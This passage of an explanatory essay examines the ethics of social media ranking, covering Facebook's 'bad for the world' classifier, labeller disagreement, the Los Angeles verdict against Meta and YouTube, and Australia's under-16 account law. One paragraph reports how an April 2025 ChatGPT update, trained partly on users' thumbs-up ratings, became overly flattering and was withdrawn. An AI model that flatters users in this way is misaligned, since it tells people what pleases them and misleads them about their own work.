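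Chang's proposal is more practical for a feed than it first appears, because a platform ranks posts billions of times a day but changes its formula far less often. People can deliberate about the formula and let software apply it. Wang describes a similar division of labour in research on allocating donated livers. Researchers simulated hundreds of rules and showed which ones involved a real trade-off, such as between equal access across regions and the total number of deaths. They left the choice among those rules to policymakers.

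It remains unclear who should decide. Chang developed her account for a person choosing how to live, who can commit to being a soldier or a devoted son. When an engineer sets w to 60%, the commitment affects millions of people who had no part in it. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* therefore reinterprets hard choices as conflicts among stakeholders, which involve debate and power as well as private reflection.

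### Is less hostility always an improvement?

The index counts every fall in polarization as good, but Stray and colleagues write that conflict is "a basic feature of democracy" and not necessarily harmful. They want to reduce hostility between the parties without making people agree about everything. They draw on agonistic theories of democracy, which welcome conflict between opponents who accept each other's right to take part.

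But hostility can be justified, and a feeling thermometer doesn't measure whether it is. If a feed in 1850 had made American abolitionists feel 1.5 degrees warmer towards supporters of slavery, few people today would count that as progress, unless it had helped to end slavery sooner.

The same problem affects the score that Downrank Toxic used. Its moral outrage classifier is designed to detect anger or disgust at people who seem to violate the writer's ethical values. A furious post accusing a politician of taking bribes would fit that definition whether or not the accusation was true. The formula gives moral outrage only a small weight, but in principle it can demote posts that express justified anger as well as those that don't.

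One answer is that hostility matters mainly because of its effects, such as political violence and contempt for democratic rules. The evidence that it has these effects is disputed. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have found little connection between affective polarization and support for violence or undemocratic behaviour. Their experiment reduced polarization but had no detectable effect on support for violence. Its clearest benefit beyond polarization was that participants became slightly more likely to say that most people can be trusted.

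Polarization seems to have fallen because participants became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own by about the same amount, though neither change is statistically significant by itself. The index counts liking one's own party less as an improvement, whether it reflects more independent thinking or general disillusionment with politics.

Hostility can still be harmful. Most partisans today do not face opponents as bad as slaveholders, and people often dislike the other side because of mistaken beliefs about it. A modest reduction in hostility is probably good in present-day America, but a platform should have to defend that judgement before it applies the same formula to every country where it operates.

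### Effects that nobody can foresee

Even if people agreed on the weights and on the value of less hostility, they would know only the effects the experiment measured. A change to every American's feed could affect elections, laws and wars for generations. James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that such unforeseeable effects threaten any theory in which the right action is the one with the best consequences overall.

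Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who mercifully spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Trivial acts can also have consequences this large, because almost anything that changes when a couple conceives a child changes which child they have. If millions of people spend 19 seconds longer on X each day, different people will eventually be born, and their actions will affect everyone after them. The foreseeable consequences are a tiny part of the total, so Lenman concludes that we have almost no idea which actions have the best results.

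The most common reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. Sparing the woman might lead to a tyrant, but killing her might equally lead to one. If there is no reason to expect either choice to do better in the distant future, the decision should depend on foreseeable effects.

Lenman doubts that ignorance justifies treating the possibilities as equally likely. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), accepts that it does in some cases but not others. When someone helps an old woman across the road, every story in which this leads to a distant disaster has an equally plausible opposite. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no obvious way to weigh them.

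The 19 seconds produce only simple cluelessness about who will be born, but the political effects of a calmer feed seem to produce the complex kind. Less hostility might make compromise easier and political violence rarer. It might also reduce turnout or weaken reform movements, which often depend on anger. These effects have different mechanisms and different evidence behind them, so we have no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

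Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that a new feed certainly does 1 unit of good in the short run, and in the long run does either 1,000 units of good, with probability p, or 1,000 units of harm. Then

expected value = 1 + 1,000 × (2p − 1)

If p is exactly 50%, the long-run effects cancel and the feed's expected value is 1, but the expected value is negative whenever p is below 49.95%. If the evidence shows only that p is between 45% and 55%, the expected value could be anything from −99 to +101, and the experiment's measured benefit hardly affects it.

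One response to complex cluelessness is to make a best guess at p and act on it, since people have to act anyway. But a slightly different guess, equally well supported, would reverse the decision. Another response is to deny that morality depends only on consequences. A platform that deceives its users wrongs them, whatever happens in 200 years. But almost every moral theory gives consequences some weight, and a choice between two honest feeds might violate no one's rights.

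The long-run effects of a feed may also be smaller than assumed. Opinions that a feed has shifted may shift back, and other influences may outweigh the feed's. This is plausible for a change of 1.5 degrees, although a small shift could still decide a close election. Stray and colleagues expect the effects to grow if a whole platform adopts such a feed, because less polarized users share posts that are less polarizing, and politicians and journalists may adapt to the new ranking. Their experiment could not test this, because everyone else on the platforms still had the old feed.

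A company can reduce the risk by introducing a feed in some regions before others and deciding in advance which results would make it stop. It could also restore the old ranking within a day, but that wouldn't undo any effect the new feed had on an election held in the meantime.

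## How Facebook trained software to predict what is "bad for the world"

Two of the five feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge relied on classifiers trained on people's ratings of online comments. These ratings are labels, which are judgements attached to the examples a program learns from. Labels such as "insult" or "threat" are fairly narrow. In 2020, Facebook asked users to label posts much more broadly, as good or bad for the world, and trained software to predict their answers.

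### Two experiments

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) described the work in The New York Times that November, shortly after Facebook's emergency ranking changes for the election. Engineers and data scientists had just posted the results on the company's internal network under the name "P(Bad for the World)". An opinion piece in The Information explained that the P stands for the probability that a user would rate a given post as bad for the world.

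The team began by surveying users about posts they had seen. Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people, which alarmed some employees. The pattern was strongest among the 1% or 2% of posts with the widest reach, according to an internal analysis quoted in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024).

One explanation is that bad posts spread further. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had written in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like them. Reach also changes who sees a post, which could also be part of the explanation. For example, 5% of a party's supporters and 60% of its opponents might call an activist's post bad. If only supporters see it, it gets a rating of 5%. If the same post spreads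 to an audience that is half supporters and half opponents, the rating rises to 32.5%.

The team then trained a classifier to predict which posts users would consider bad for the world, and Facebook demoted those posts in some users' feeds. In early tests, these users saw fewer objectionable posts but opened Facebook less often. Facebook's executives closely watch the number of visits, which the company calls sessions. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote in its summary, and it decided to try something else.

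In the second experiment, the software demoted more posts, but each one less strongly. A larger number of objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent on Facebook did not fall. Facebook approved this version.

The strength of a demotion can matter as much as the choice of which posts to demote. In the invented feed from the first section, a rant about cycle lanes came first with a score of 0.290, ahead of a school report with 0.2725 and a wedding photograph with 0.255. Halving the rant's score would put it last, but cutting it by 10%, to 0.261, would only move it to second place, where most people would still see it.

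Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, told the Times that the company never changed the News Feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent, which doesn't rule out time spent as one of the reasons. He also said the people who had talked to the newspaper had no authority over such decisions. That is a good reason to be cautious about their account of executives' motives, but it casts little doubt on the results, because the reporters had read the team's summary.

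The Times did not publish that summary. Some related documents, including the analysis of widely seen posts, have since been made available on FBarchive, which New America's *Meta's Missteps* describes as a Harvard platform for exploring the files that Frances Haugen leaked. Neither the Times nor Cunningham and colleagues report how much sessions fell in the first experiment or how long it ran.

### Would people have come back?

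The length of the test matters because demoting bad posts can reduce use at first and increase it later. Cunningham and colleagues collected several examples after a workshop with employees of seven large platforms. In one, YouTube demoted videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. People were watching 0.5% less after three weeks, but after three months they were watching more than a comparison group without the change.

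Facebook ran a longer test in the opposite direction, giving a random group of users a feed with fewer of its measures against low-quality posts. After a month, these users were more active than others by most metrics and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than others.

According to the workshop paper, experiments used to decide whether to launch a feature usually last one to two weeks. If Facebook's first experiment was that short, the company may have weakened a change that would eventually have brought people back more often. But the measures with the largest effect in Facebook's two-year test targeted clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements, which few people miss. Some users may value angry political posts that others consider bad for the world, and those users might have stayed away.

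A permanent fall in sessions would have hurt Facebook's advertising business but not necessarily users, since people paid to leave Facebook felt slightly better on average. Facebook continued to use surveys in ranking, and said in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021) that engagement would remain "one of many types of signals".

### "Correct the record" and "hate bait"

Before the election, Facebook's employees had developed two other tools that the company restricted or never launched. In both cases, reducing harm seemed to conflict with treating the political parties equally.

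The first, "correct the record", would have notified people who had interacted with false news and directed them to a fact-check. Facebook already did something similar for Covid-19. Axios' *Facebook will notify users who engaged with coronavirus misinformation* (2020) reported that people who had liked, commented on or reacted to a debunked post about the virus would receive a notice with a link to the World Health Organization. Employees wanted to extend the notices to other subjects, but two people familiar with the discussions told the Times that policy executives vetoed this because the notices would have gone disproportionately to people who shared false news from right-wing websites.

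The second tool was a classifier for "hate bait", meaning posts that don't break the rules on hate speech but provoke many hateful comments. Facebook used it to demote posts in groups but not on pages, where publishers post. Two people with knowledge of those conversations said the policy team had found that applying it to pages would mostly affect right-wing publishers.

Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this area, denied that Facebook had shelved either project because of politics or because it reduced use of the site. He said "correct the record" had been less effective than the company hoped, and that it had chosen other ways to limit misinformation. He also said that demoting pages for hate bait could unfairly punish publishers for what their followers wrote, and that opponents could reduce a page's reach by filling it with hateful comments.

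Rosen's explanation of the hate bait decision is somewhat persuasive. It makes some sense to hold groups to a stricter standard than newspapers, because a group's administrators can often decide who joins, while a newspaper has little control over who comments on its page. His explanation of the other decision is harder to assess without the test results. Facebook's *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (2020) announced new versions of the Covid-19 notices that December, which suggests the company still thought such notices were worthwhile, though perhaps the first ones had not worked well.

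Other employees supported the Times' sources. In December 2020, BuzzFeed News quoted the farewell post of a Facebook data scientist who claimed to have seen a dozen proposals to measure the quality of posts "diluted or killed" because they would have affected conservative content more. A second departing data scientist listed the ten American pages that had attracted the largest volume of probable hate speech in their comments over two weeks, and all ten were associated with conservative outlets or personalities. The list makes it believable that the policy team expected an unequal effect, but it doesn't show that conservative pages in general attract more hate, because software had identified the comments and a ranking by volume favours pages with many followers.

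Both accounts may be partly right, since a company can have several reasons for a decision and the people involved may remember different ones.

Equal treatment can mean applying the same rule to both parties, or choosing a rule that affects both equally. Suppose the right and the left each have 1,000 pages, and 100 of the right-wing pages and 20 of the left-wing pages regularly provoke hateful comments. With a perfect detector, Facebook would demote those 100 pages on the right and 20 on the left. To demote equal numbers, it would have to spare 80 of those right-wing pages or demote 80 left-wing pages that don't provoke hate.

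An unequal effect therefore doesn't prove bias. In 2022, Gizmodo described a preprint in which researchers at MIT and Yale found that Twitter had suspended Republicans much more often than Democrats, but that Republicans had also posted substantially more misinformation before the 2020 election. Left-leaning fact-checkers might have decided what counted as misinformation, so for the version that *Nature* published in 2024, Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues asked ordinary people to rate the news sites that users had linked to. Conservatives had shared more links to low-quality sites even when only Republicans did the rating.

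The policy executives may still have had a good reason to hesitate. A detector for hateful comments also learns from labels, and if most of the labellers shared one political outlook, its errors could mainly affect the other side. A large difference in how the tool affects the two sides is a good reason to check for this bias. But if the check finds none, limiting the tool anyway exposes users to more hateful comments just to make its effects look even.

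### What Americans call bad for the world

Since 2023, the Neely Center at the University of Southern California has regularly surveyed American adults about what they see online. Its *Neely Indices Key Findings* (2023) describes a nationally representative sample of 1,965 people. Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years* reports that in the wave that ended in January 2025, 33% of X's users and 25% of Facebook's said they had seen something in the past four weeks that they considered bad for the world, the highest rates among 16 services.

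The Center also asked what this content was about and what effects people expected it to have. The topics included politics, local news, health and crime. The expected effects included misleading others, stirring up hate or fear between groups, increasing polarization, and making violence more likely. *What on social media is bad for the world?* prints the same four percentages for the main topics as for the main effects, so one set is probably a mistake and neither is safe to rely on.

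These surveys show that many Americans see posts they consider bad for the world, but they don't show whether people agree on which posts those are. One person may answer yes because of a false story about election fraud, and another because of the fact-check that Facebook attached to it. Facebook's survey was more useful for training software because its questions were about particular posts.

The wording also affects what people report. The Neely Center's question gives "misleading, hateful, or unnecessarily divisive" content as examples, which may bring those kinds to mind more than others. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had often found significant differences between users' answers about whether they liked a post and whether it was good for the world. They had found similar differences between answers about whether a post made the user angry and whether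 it would make people angry.

A company can take advantage of this by trying out different wordings until one yields what Cunningham and colleagues call "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention". They add that, according to former employees, Facebook chose the question about the world because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. If so, the survey did not independently confirm that Facebook was demoting the right posts, because the company had picked a question whose answers would largely agree with its existing measures. But the answers still came from users, who could have called the demoted posts good.

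Predicting the answers is also difficult. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and individual users' survey answers about posts, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would mean no relation. Such predictions account for about 4% of the variation in people's answers. They can still be useful for ranking, because the errors partly cancel out over millions of posts, but they are a poor basis for judging any single post.

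### Three readings of one score

A score of 60% from Facebook's classifier could be a prediction of what users will say about a post, a prediction of what informed and impartial people would say about it, or an estimate of whether the post is bad for the world, whatever anyone thinks.

The engineers built the classifier to predict whether users would say in a survey that a post was "bad for the world." They could check its predictions against survey answers that they had held back from training. The company needs a theory of ethics only when it treats a correct prediction as proof that the post is bad. The theory that would justify this is a simple form of subjectivism, which holds that calling something bad just means that the speaker, or most of the speaker's society, disapproves of it.

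The main objection to the version about society is that it makes the majority infallible. In a country where most people approve of imprisoning gay men, someone who called this wrong would be mistaken by definition. The theory also misdescribes the survey responses, because a user who says a post is bad for the world is usually making a claim about its effects, not about how many other users dislike it.

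On the second reading, the classifier can predict users' answers perfectly and still be wrong, because users may be ignorant or biased. This fits the ideal observer theory, which the philosopher Roderick Firth set out in 1952. In his version, an act is wrong if an ideal observer would disapprove of it. The observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine how the act affects everyone, has no personal stake in it or strong emotions about it, and is consistent, but is otherwise an ordinary person.

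No company can hire such an observer, but it can pay people to check a post's sources before rating it, and it can exclude anyone with a stake in the result. Google already pays people to rate search results using written guidelines, though this gives whoever writes the guidelines much of the influence over the ratings.

Richard Brandt, another American philosopher, objected that ideal observers might disagree. Two people could know every fact about a blasphemous cartoon, feel calm about it and have nothing to gain, but still disagree because one grew up in a devout family. Firth could also require the observer to have the right values, but then the theory would need some other account of which values are right.

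The third reading fits moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone thinks or would think. Realists can easily explain how a whole society could be wrong, but they find it harder to explain how anyone discovers moral facts. In *Ethics* (1977), J. L. Mackie argued that people's different ways of life explain their moral disagreements better than some of them perceiving moral facts more accurately would. Realists reply that people also disagree about history and economics, where there are facts to discover, and that many moral disagreements are really about non-moral facts, such as whether a vaccine is safe.

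If realism is true, labels are evidence about a fact, and collecting more of them helps only if people are more often right than wrong. Suppose 101 people independently judge a post and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will then be right about 98% of the time. But if a common prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time, even though it will typically be just as large.

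A single post can show how far the readings differ. Suppose an activist posts a secretly filmed video from a slaughterhouse, and the classifier gives it a score of 60%. Of the users who see it, 80% call it bad for the world, mostly because it is gruesome. Informed and impartial people would know that the video is genuine and shows common practice, but 60% of them would still call it bad because they would expect it to turn people against slaughterhouse workers. Suppose also that animal suffering matters far more than almost anyone now believes, and that the video does more good than harm by persuading people to eat less meat.

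| What the score should estimate | Correct answer | The classifier's 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Users' answers | 80% say bad | Too low |
| Informed and impartial answers | 60% say bad | Correct |
| A fact independent of opinion | Not bad | Too high |

An engineer who corrected the classifier according to the first row would raise the score, and one who somehow knew the third row would lower it. (No single post can refute a probability of 60%, but a classifier that gave similar scores to many harmless posts would be badly wrong on the third reading.)

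Facebook had direct evidence only for the first reading. Users' answers may be decent evidence for the other two when users can judge the matter from the post itself, such as whether a comment is cruel. They are much weaker evidence about a story on discarded ballots that most users haven't checked.

Facebook therefore needed another reason to demote posts that users would call bad. A plausible one is that someone has to decide what billions of people see, and users have at least as much right to influence that decision as Facebook's staff. This argument is about authority, so it doesn't depend on whether the users are right.

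### When the labellers disagree

Users rarely agree on what is bad, so engineers have to turn conflicting answers into something software can learn from. Suppose ten people rate a post that mocks a regional accent. All three raters who have the accent call the post bad, but only one of the other seven does.

| Method | Result | Is the post bad? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 4 of 10 say bad | No |
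| Separate model for each group | 14% of one group, 100% of the other | No single answer |
| Simulated jury of 12, half with the accent | 6.9 of 12 expected to say bad | Yes |

Majority voting is the simplest method and has long been the usual one. It gives the software one answer per post, but it drops the four people's objections from the training data. If the same group is outvoted on every post of this kind, the software will learn to treat mocking their accent as harmless.

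Engineers can instead keep each labeller's answer separate. In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022), Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained a model to predict each labeller's answer. It predicted the majority's view at least as well as a model trained only on majority votes. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), Eve Fleisig and colleagues built a model that predicts which group a text might offend, then estimates how members of that group would rate it. These methods preserve the disagreement, but someone must still decide whether to demote the post.

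In *Jury Learning* (2022), Mitchell Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how individual labellers would judge a comment. The person using the system chooses the make-up of a simulated jury, for example half women or a third Black. The software then fills the seats with labellers from its data and predicts their votes to reach a decision. When the researchers asked people who work on moderation to compose juries, their choices changed 14% of the decisions.

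In the accent example, the result depends on how many of the twelve seats go to people with the accent. With four seats, the software would predict about 5.1 votes for "bad". Five seats would give 6, a tie, and six would give 6.9. So whoever chooses the mix of jurors may decide the case without looking at the post.

People with the accent might deserve more seats than their share of the population, because they probably know better how such jokes affect people and they bear the consequences. But those consequences also give them a stake in the matter, which the ideal observer is not supposed to have. In this example, the software has data from only three of them. A fourth might have found the joke funny, and a model that predicts opinions from accents will treat that person as an exception or miss them altogether.

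If the groups are political parties, choosing the jury raises the same problem as the hate bait detector. A company can avoid taking sides by promoting only posts that both groups approve of, as the Diverse Approval feed did. Cunningham and colleagues report that an internal Facebook study from 2020 found that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be much higher quality than those that attracted only one side. Requiring approval from both sides works well for choosing posts to promote but poorly for choosing posts to demote, because if either side could have a post demoted by objecting to it, each side's sharper criticism of the other would be demoted.

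### Whose judgements language models reproduce

Companies can now use a language-model rater (a large language model instructed to score or classify content) to judge whether a post is bad for the world, which is cheaper than surveying users. But the model's output also comes from human judgements, in the text it was trained on and in the ratings its developers used to train it further, and it is harder to tell whose judgements these were than with a survey.

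In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments with LLMs* (2025), Huaman Sun and colleagues compared nine language models' ratings of how polite or offensive texts were with people's ratings. Most models' ratings were closer to those of White participants than to those of Black or Asian participants. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group did not reliably bring its ratings closer to that group's, and sometimes made them less accurate. This is a reason for caution about simulating a jury just by telling a chatbot to play twelve different people. Chance and Chang's audit of reclaimed slurs found a similar weakness.

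*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Giuseppe Russo and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' judgements with people's on 1,618 real moral dilemmas. The models matched people well where nearly everyone agreed, but much less well where opinion was divided. They also drew on a narrower range of values than people did to explain their judgements.

A more capable model won't necessarily do better. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?* (2025), Jingwei Ni and colleagues found that training models to reason towards answers that a program can check generally improved their performance but made them worse at predicting how far people would disagree. That may be because such training rewards a model for reaching the one correct answer. In the accent example, a model that was 95% confident that the post was harmless would agree with the majority while giving no sign that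 four people in ten objected. (These studies tested models that companies have since replaced, so the size of the problem may have changed.)

Ratings also shape how chatbots behave. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it had made the chatbot too flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. Before the launch, users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It launched the update on the strength of the favourable test results, despite the expert testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. At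 Facebook, users' considered answers had counted against posts that kept people coming back, but at OpenAI the ratings themselves were misleading. A thumbs-up showed that a user liked an answer, but the user might have withdrawn it after learning that ChatGPT praised almost everyone's business plan.

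## How a jury and a parliament reached a verdict

When Facebook's first experiment with posts that were "bad for the world" had an awkward result, the team tried a different version. A jury, however, has to answer the questions put to it using the evidence it has heard. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided that Instagram and YouTube had harmed one young woman. Australia's parliament had already made a much broader decision about children by setting a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, which took effect on 10 December 2025.

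### The trial of Meta and YouTube

The plaintiff, known in court as Kaley or KGM, was 20 years old. According to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. She testified that she used to run to the school bathroom to check the likes on her posts, and that she developed depression and body dysmorphia, a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance. Her lawyers blamed features such as infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplaying videos and filters that beautify faces. She had also sued Snap and TikTok, which settled before the trial.

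Her lawyers showed the jury internal documents from Meta. One read: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." Another showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, even though Instagram's minimum age was 13. Duffy's *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* describes documents showing that Meta allowed beauty filters even though employees and 18 experts had raised concerns that they could be harmful.

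The companies replied that mental illness has many causes. Kaley's medical records mentioned emotional and physical abuse at home, and her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. YouTube added that her account showed only a short time on the site each day, but her lawyer answered that she often watched without logging in. Mark Zuckerberg asked the jury why people would keep using a product if they weren't having a good experience. One possible reason is that other people are using it, as with the students who used TikTok but would have paid to close it for everyone.

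The jury found that both companies had designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous, failed to warn of the risks and caused Kaley substantial harm. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, so Meta's share is $4.2 million.

In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July, and YouTube followed within days (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

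No second jury in Los Angeles had reached a verdict by early November. Novak Jones (2026) explains in *Snap settles with two teens during trial* that the plaintiffs in the next cases chosen for trial had either settled or dropped their claims, and that the next trials were due to begin in March 2027.

### How the law made the question answerable

The jury had to decide whether two companies had failed to take reasonable care and whether that failure had harmed one person, Kaley. It did not have to decide whether Instagram is good for teenage girls, which Facebook's 2019 survey could not establish. A feature's benefits might help a company show that offering it was reasonable, but another girl's enjoyment of Instagram could not make up for an injury to Kaley. A legal verdict is therefore narrower than a judgement that an outcome was good or bad overall.

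The law also simplified the question of causation. Jurors had to decide whether Kaley's compulsive use of the apps was a "substantial factor" in her problems, which in California means a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that was more than remote or trivial. They did not have to find that the apps were the only cause, or even the main one, and abuse at home could have been a substantial factor too. Kaley's lawyer argued that her difficult childhood only made the companies' conduct matter more.

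Conduct usually doesn't count as a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, so the jury still had to consider whether Kaley would have become ill anyway. But courts make an exception for cases where either of two causes would have been enough alone. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, each fire counts as a cause. By the same reasoning, if Instagram and YouTube had each been enough to make Kaley ill, neither company could have escaped liability by arguing that the other would have made her ill anyway.

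Nobody could observe Kaley's life without the apps, so the jury also needed a rule for dealing with doubt. In American civil cases, the plaintiff normally has to show that a claim is more likely to be true than false. The formula for removing a post, p > W / (W + M), can explain this standard, where p is now the probability that the company is liable, W is the harm of wrongly holding it liable and M is the harm of wrongly letting it off. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. In a criminal trial, if convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is about 91%. California requires "clear and convincing" evidence for punitive damages, which falls between the two.

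The law had set W and M for the jurors before the trial began, whereas a platform has to choose them itself. The verdict also did not have to be unanimous, because only nine of the twelve jurors have to agree in a California civil case.

### What the verdict leaves open about other users

A rule that works well for one plaintiff can give strange results for a whole population. Suppose that 1,000 heavy users of an app become depressed, that 400 of them would have stayed well without it, and that nobody can tell which 400. The chance that the app caused any one user's depression is 40%. If they all sued, all 1,000 would lose, although the app had harmed 400 of them. If the number were 600, all 1,000 would win, including 400 whom the app had not harmed.

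Real trials avoid this by collecting evidence about the individual. Kaley's jury heard from therapists and from Kaley herself, and saw her medical records and hundreds of her selfies. But the more a verdict depends on such details, the less we can learn from it about anyone else. Another girl might have used Instagram just as much and become ill for a different reason, or not become ill at all.

The findings on negligence apply more widely, because millions of other children used the same features and received no better warning. But Duffy points out that the outcome does not decide the more than 1,500 similar cases. Kaley's case was a bellwether, a test case chosen to show both sides how juries might react to the others. Courts don't choose bellwethers at random, so even a long series of them would be poor evidence of how often social media harms its users.

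### Can design be separated from speech?

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers avoided it by suing over how the companies had built their platforms instead of over particular posts. The judge accepted the distinction and let the case go to trial.

Mike Masnick, a longstanding critic of Meta, rejects the separation of design from content in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand* (2026). He imagines an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay, recommendations and notifications, but where every video shows paint drying. Nobody would become addicted to it, so he concludes that the features are harmful only because of the content they deliver. He also quotes Eric Goldman, a law professor, who calls the line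 between design and publication "illusory" because a social media service consists of other people's content and its design is a set of editorial decisions about how to present that content.

The paint example shows that the features can't do harm without interesting content, but they may still add to the harm when the content is interesting. A slot machine that never paid out would bore everyone too, yet the speed of a real slot machine may still affect gamblers. Researchers can test a feature's contribution by changing it while keeping the posts the same. If teenagers sleep longer when an app sends the same messages in the morning instead of at 2 a.m., the timing was causing some of the harm.

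This test works well for notifications and autoplay but badly for recommendations. A system that recommends dieting videos to an anxious girl is choosing what she sees, so changing its recommendations changes the content. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as expression that the First Amendment protects, much like a newspaper's choice of articles. The Court left open whether the same is true of an algorithm that responds only to how users behave. The critics are therefore probably wrong about features such as notifications and autoplay in Kaley's case, but they may be right about recommendations, which affect the content of a feed most.

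Techdirt also warns that every website makes decisions about presentation, even a small forum that shows the newest posts first. Such a forum would probably win a negligence case, because that design is hardly reckless, but it might not be able to afford the trial. Section 230 often lets websites end lawsuits early and cheaply. Sending every design dispute to a jury would take away much of that benefit, even if juries never made a mistake.

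### Australia's age limit

Australia's law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop people under 16 from having accounts. Platforms that fail can be fined tens of millions of dollars, and nobody has to show that social media harmed a particular child. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online regulator, considered that the law covered ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, YouTube and X. Children and parents face no penalty, and children may still watch whatever is available without an account.

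Two groups of researchers surveyed children just before the law took effect and again about three months later. One group, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), was independent of the regulator and published *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* in the *BMJ*, a medical journal. They recruited 436 adolescents and surveyed 408 of them again. More than 85% of those under 16 had used at least one restricted platform in the previous week, mostly through their own accounts. Between 15% and 19% of users under 16 had used a fake account, and only 2% or 3% had used software that hides their location.

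The main analysis compared adolescents just under 16 with those just over it. The two groups should be similar apart from the law, so a sudden jump in use at 16 would suggest that the law was working. The researchers found no clear jump, but only 87 participants were close enough to the cut-off to count in the analysis of daily use. The estimated difference was about 5 percentage points, and the margin of error ran from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other. Those figures are compatible with almost any effect, and Barnes and colleagues say that the study was too small. (Sixteen is also the age at which Australians can start learning to drive, which might change how they use social media whatever the law says.)

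The regulator's evaluation had more participants but no comparison group. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15, and one parent of each, before and after the change.

| Measure | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
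| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Agreed that children without social media miss out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents unaware of their child's social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The last row covers only parents whose children had used social media in the past four weeks. Some of those children may have begun to hide what they were doing, or their parents may have assumed that the law had dealt with the problem. The survey included no question to distinguish these explanations. Most children reported little or no change in their well-being or their offline activities.

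Comparing the same children before and after a law can't separate its effects from everything else that happened in between. These children had grown a few months older and had their summer holidays. They may have moved their conversations to messaging apps because of the law, but some of the rise in messaging would probably have happened anyway. In the survey by Barnes and colleagues, at least a fifth of every age group said they were spending more time on messaging apps, including a group over 16 that was not subject to the law.

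### The same figures, judged by different aims

The law looks more successful to people who wanted it to remove accounts than to people who wanted children to use social media less. Account ownership fell by ten percentage points, but use fell by only four, and children said they were on social media as often as before. Andy Burrows, who runs the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, judged the ban by its effect on use. Central FM's *Worrying study shows Australia's social media ban has made no meaningful difference* quotes his view that the ban had made no real difference to how long teenagers spend on high-risk sites.

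The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had hoped that more children would be playing outside with their friends. In *More than 80% of kids still using social media despite ban*, Lisa Given, a researcher at RMIT University in Melbourne, compares this hope with the regulator's finding that offline activities had hardly changed. The *BMJ* survey was more encouraging, because 25% to 39% of each age group said they were spending more time outdoors and fewer than 10% said less. But those figures again include the over-16s, and people asked about a change tend to remember one.

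The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, describes the law as the start of a cultural shift. In Outlook India's *Australia's Under-16 Social Media Ban Falls Short as Most Teens Remain Online*, she compares it to the introduction of compulsory seatbelts in the 1970s, which also met with objections. The figures on social norms give her view some support. The share of children who said that most people their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. If fear of missing out keeps people on a platform, these beliefs could change before behaviour does.

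But the comparison with seatbelts has an important weakness. Seatbelts clearly saved lives once people wore them. It is much less clear that keeping 15-year-olds off Instagram improves their lives, even if the law succeeds. In the experiments that paid people to leave Facebook and Instagram, average well-being rose only slightly, and the participants were not children.

A different defence is that nobody has properly tested the law yet. Half of the children who still had an account said a platform had never asked them to confirm their age, and 37% said their account listed them as 16 or older. The Age Verification Providers Association's *BMJ publishes research confirming age assurance is not being deployed in Australia* concludes that platforms had barely begun to use age checks. The association represents companies that sell these checks, so it has an obvious interest in this conclusion,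 but the regulator's figures support it.

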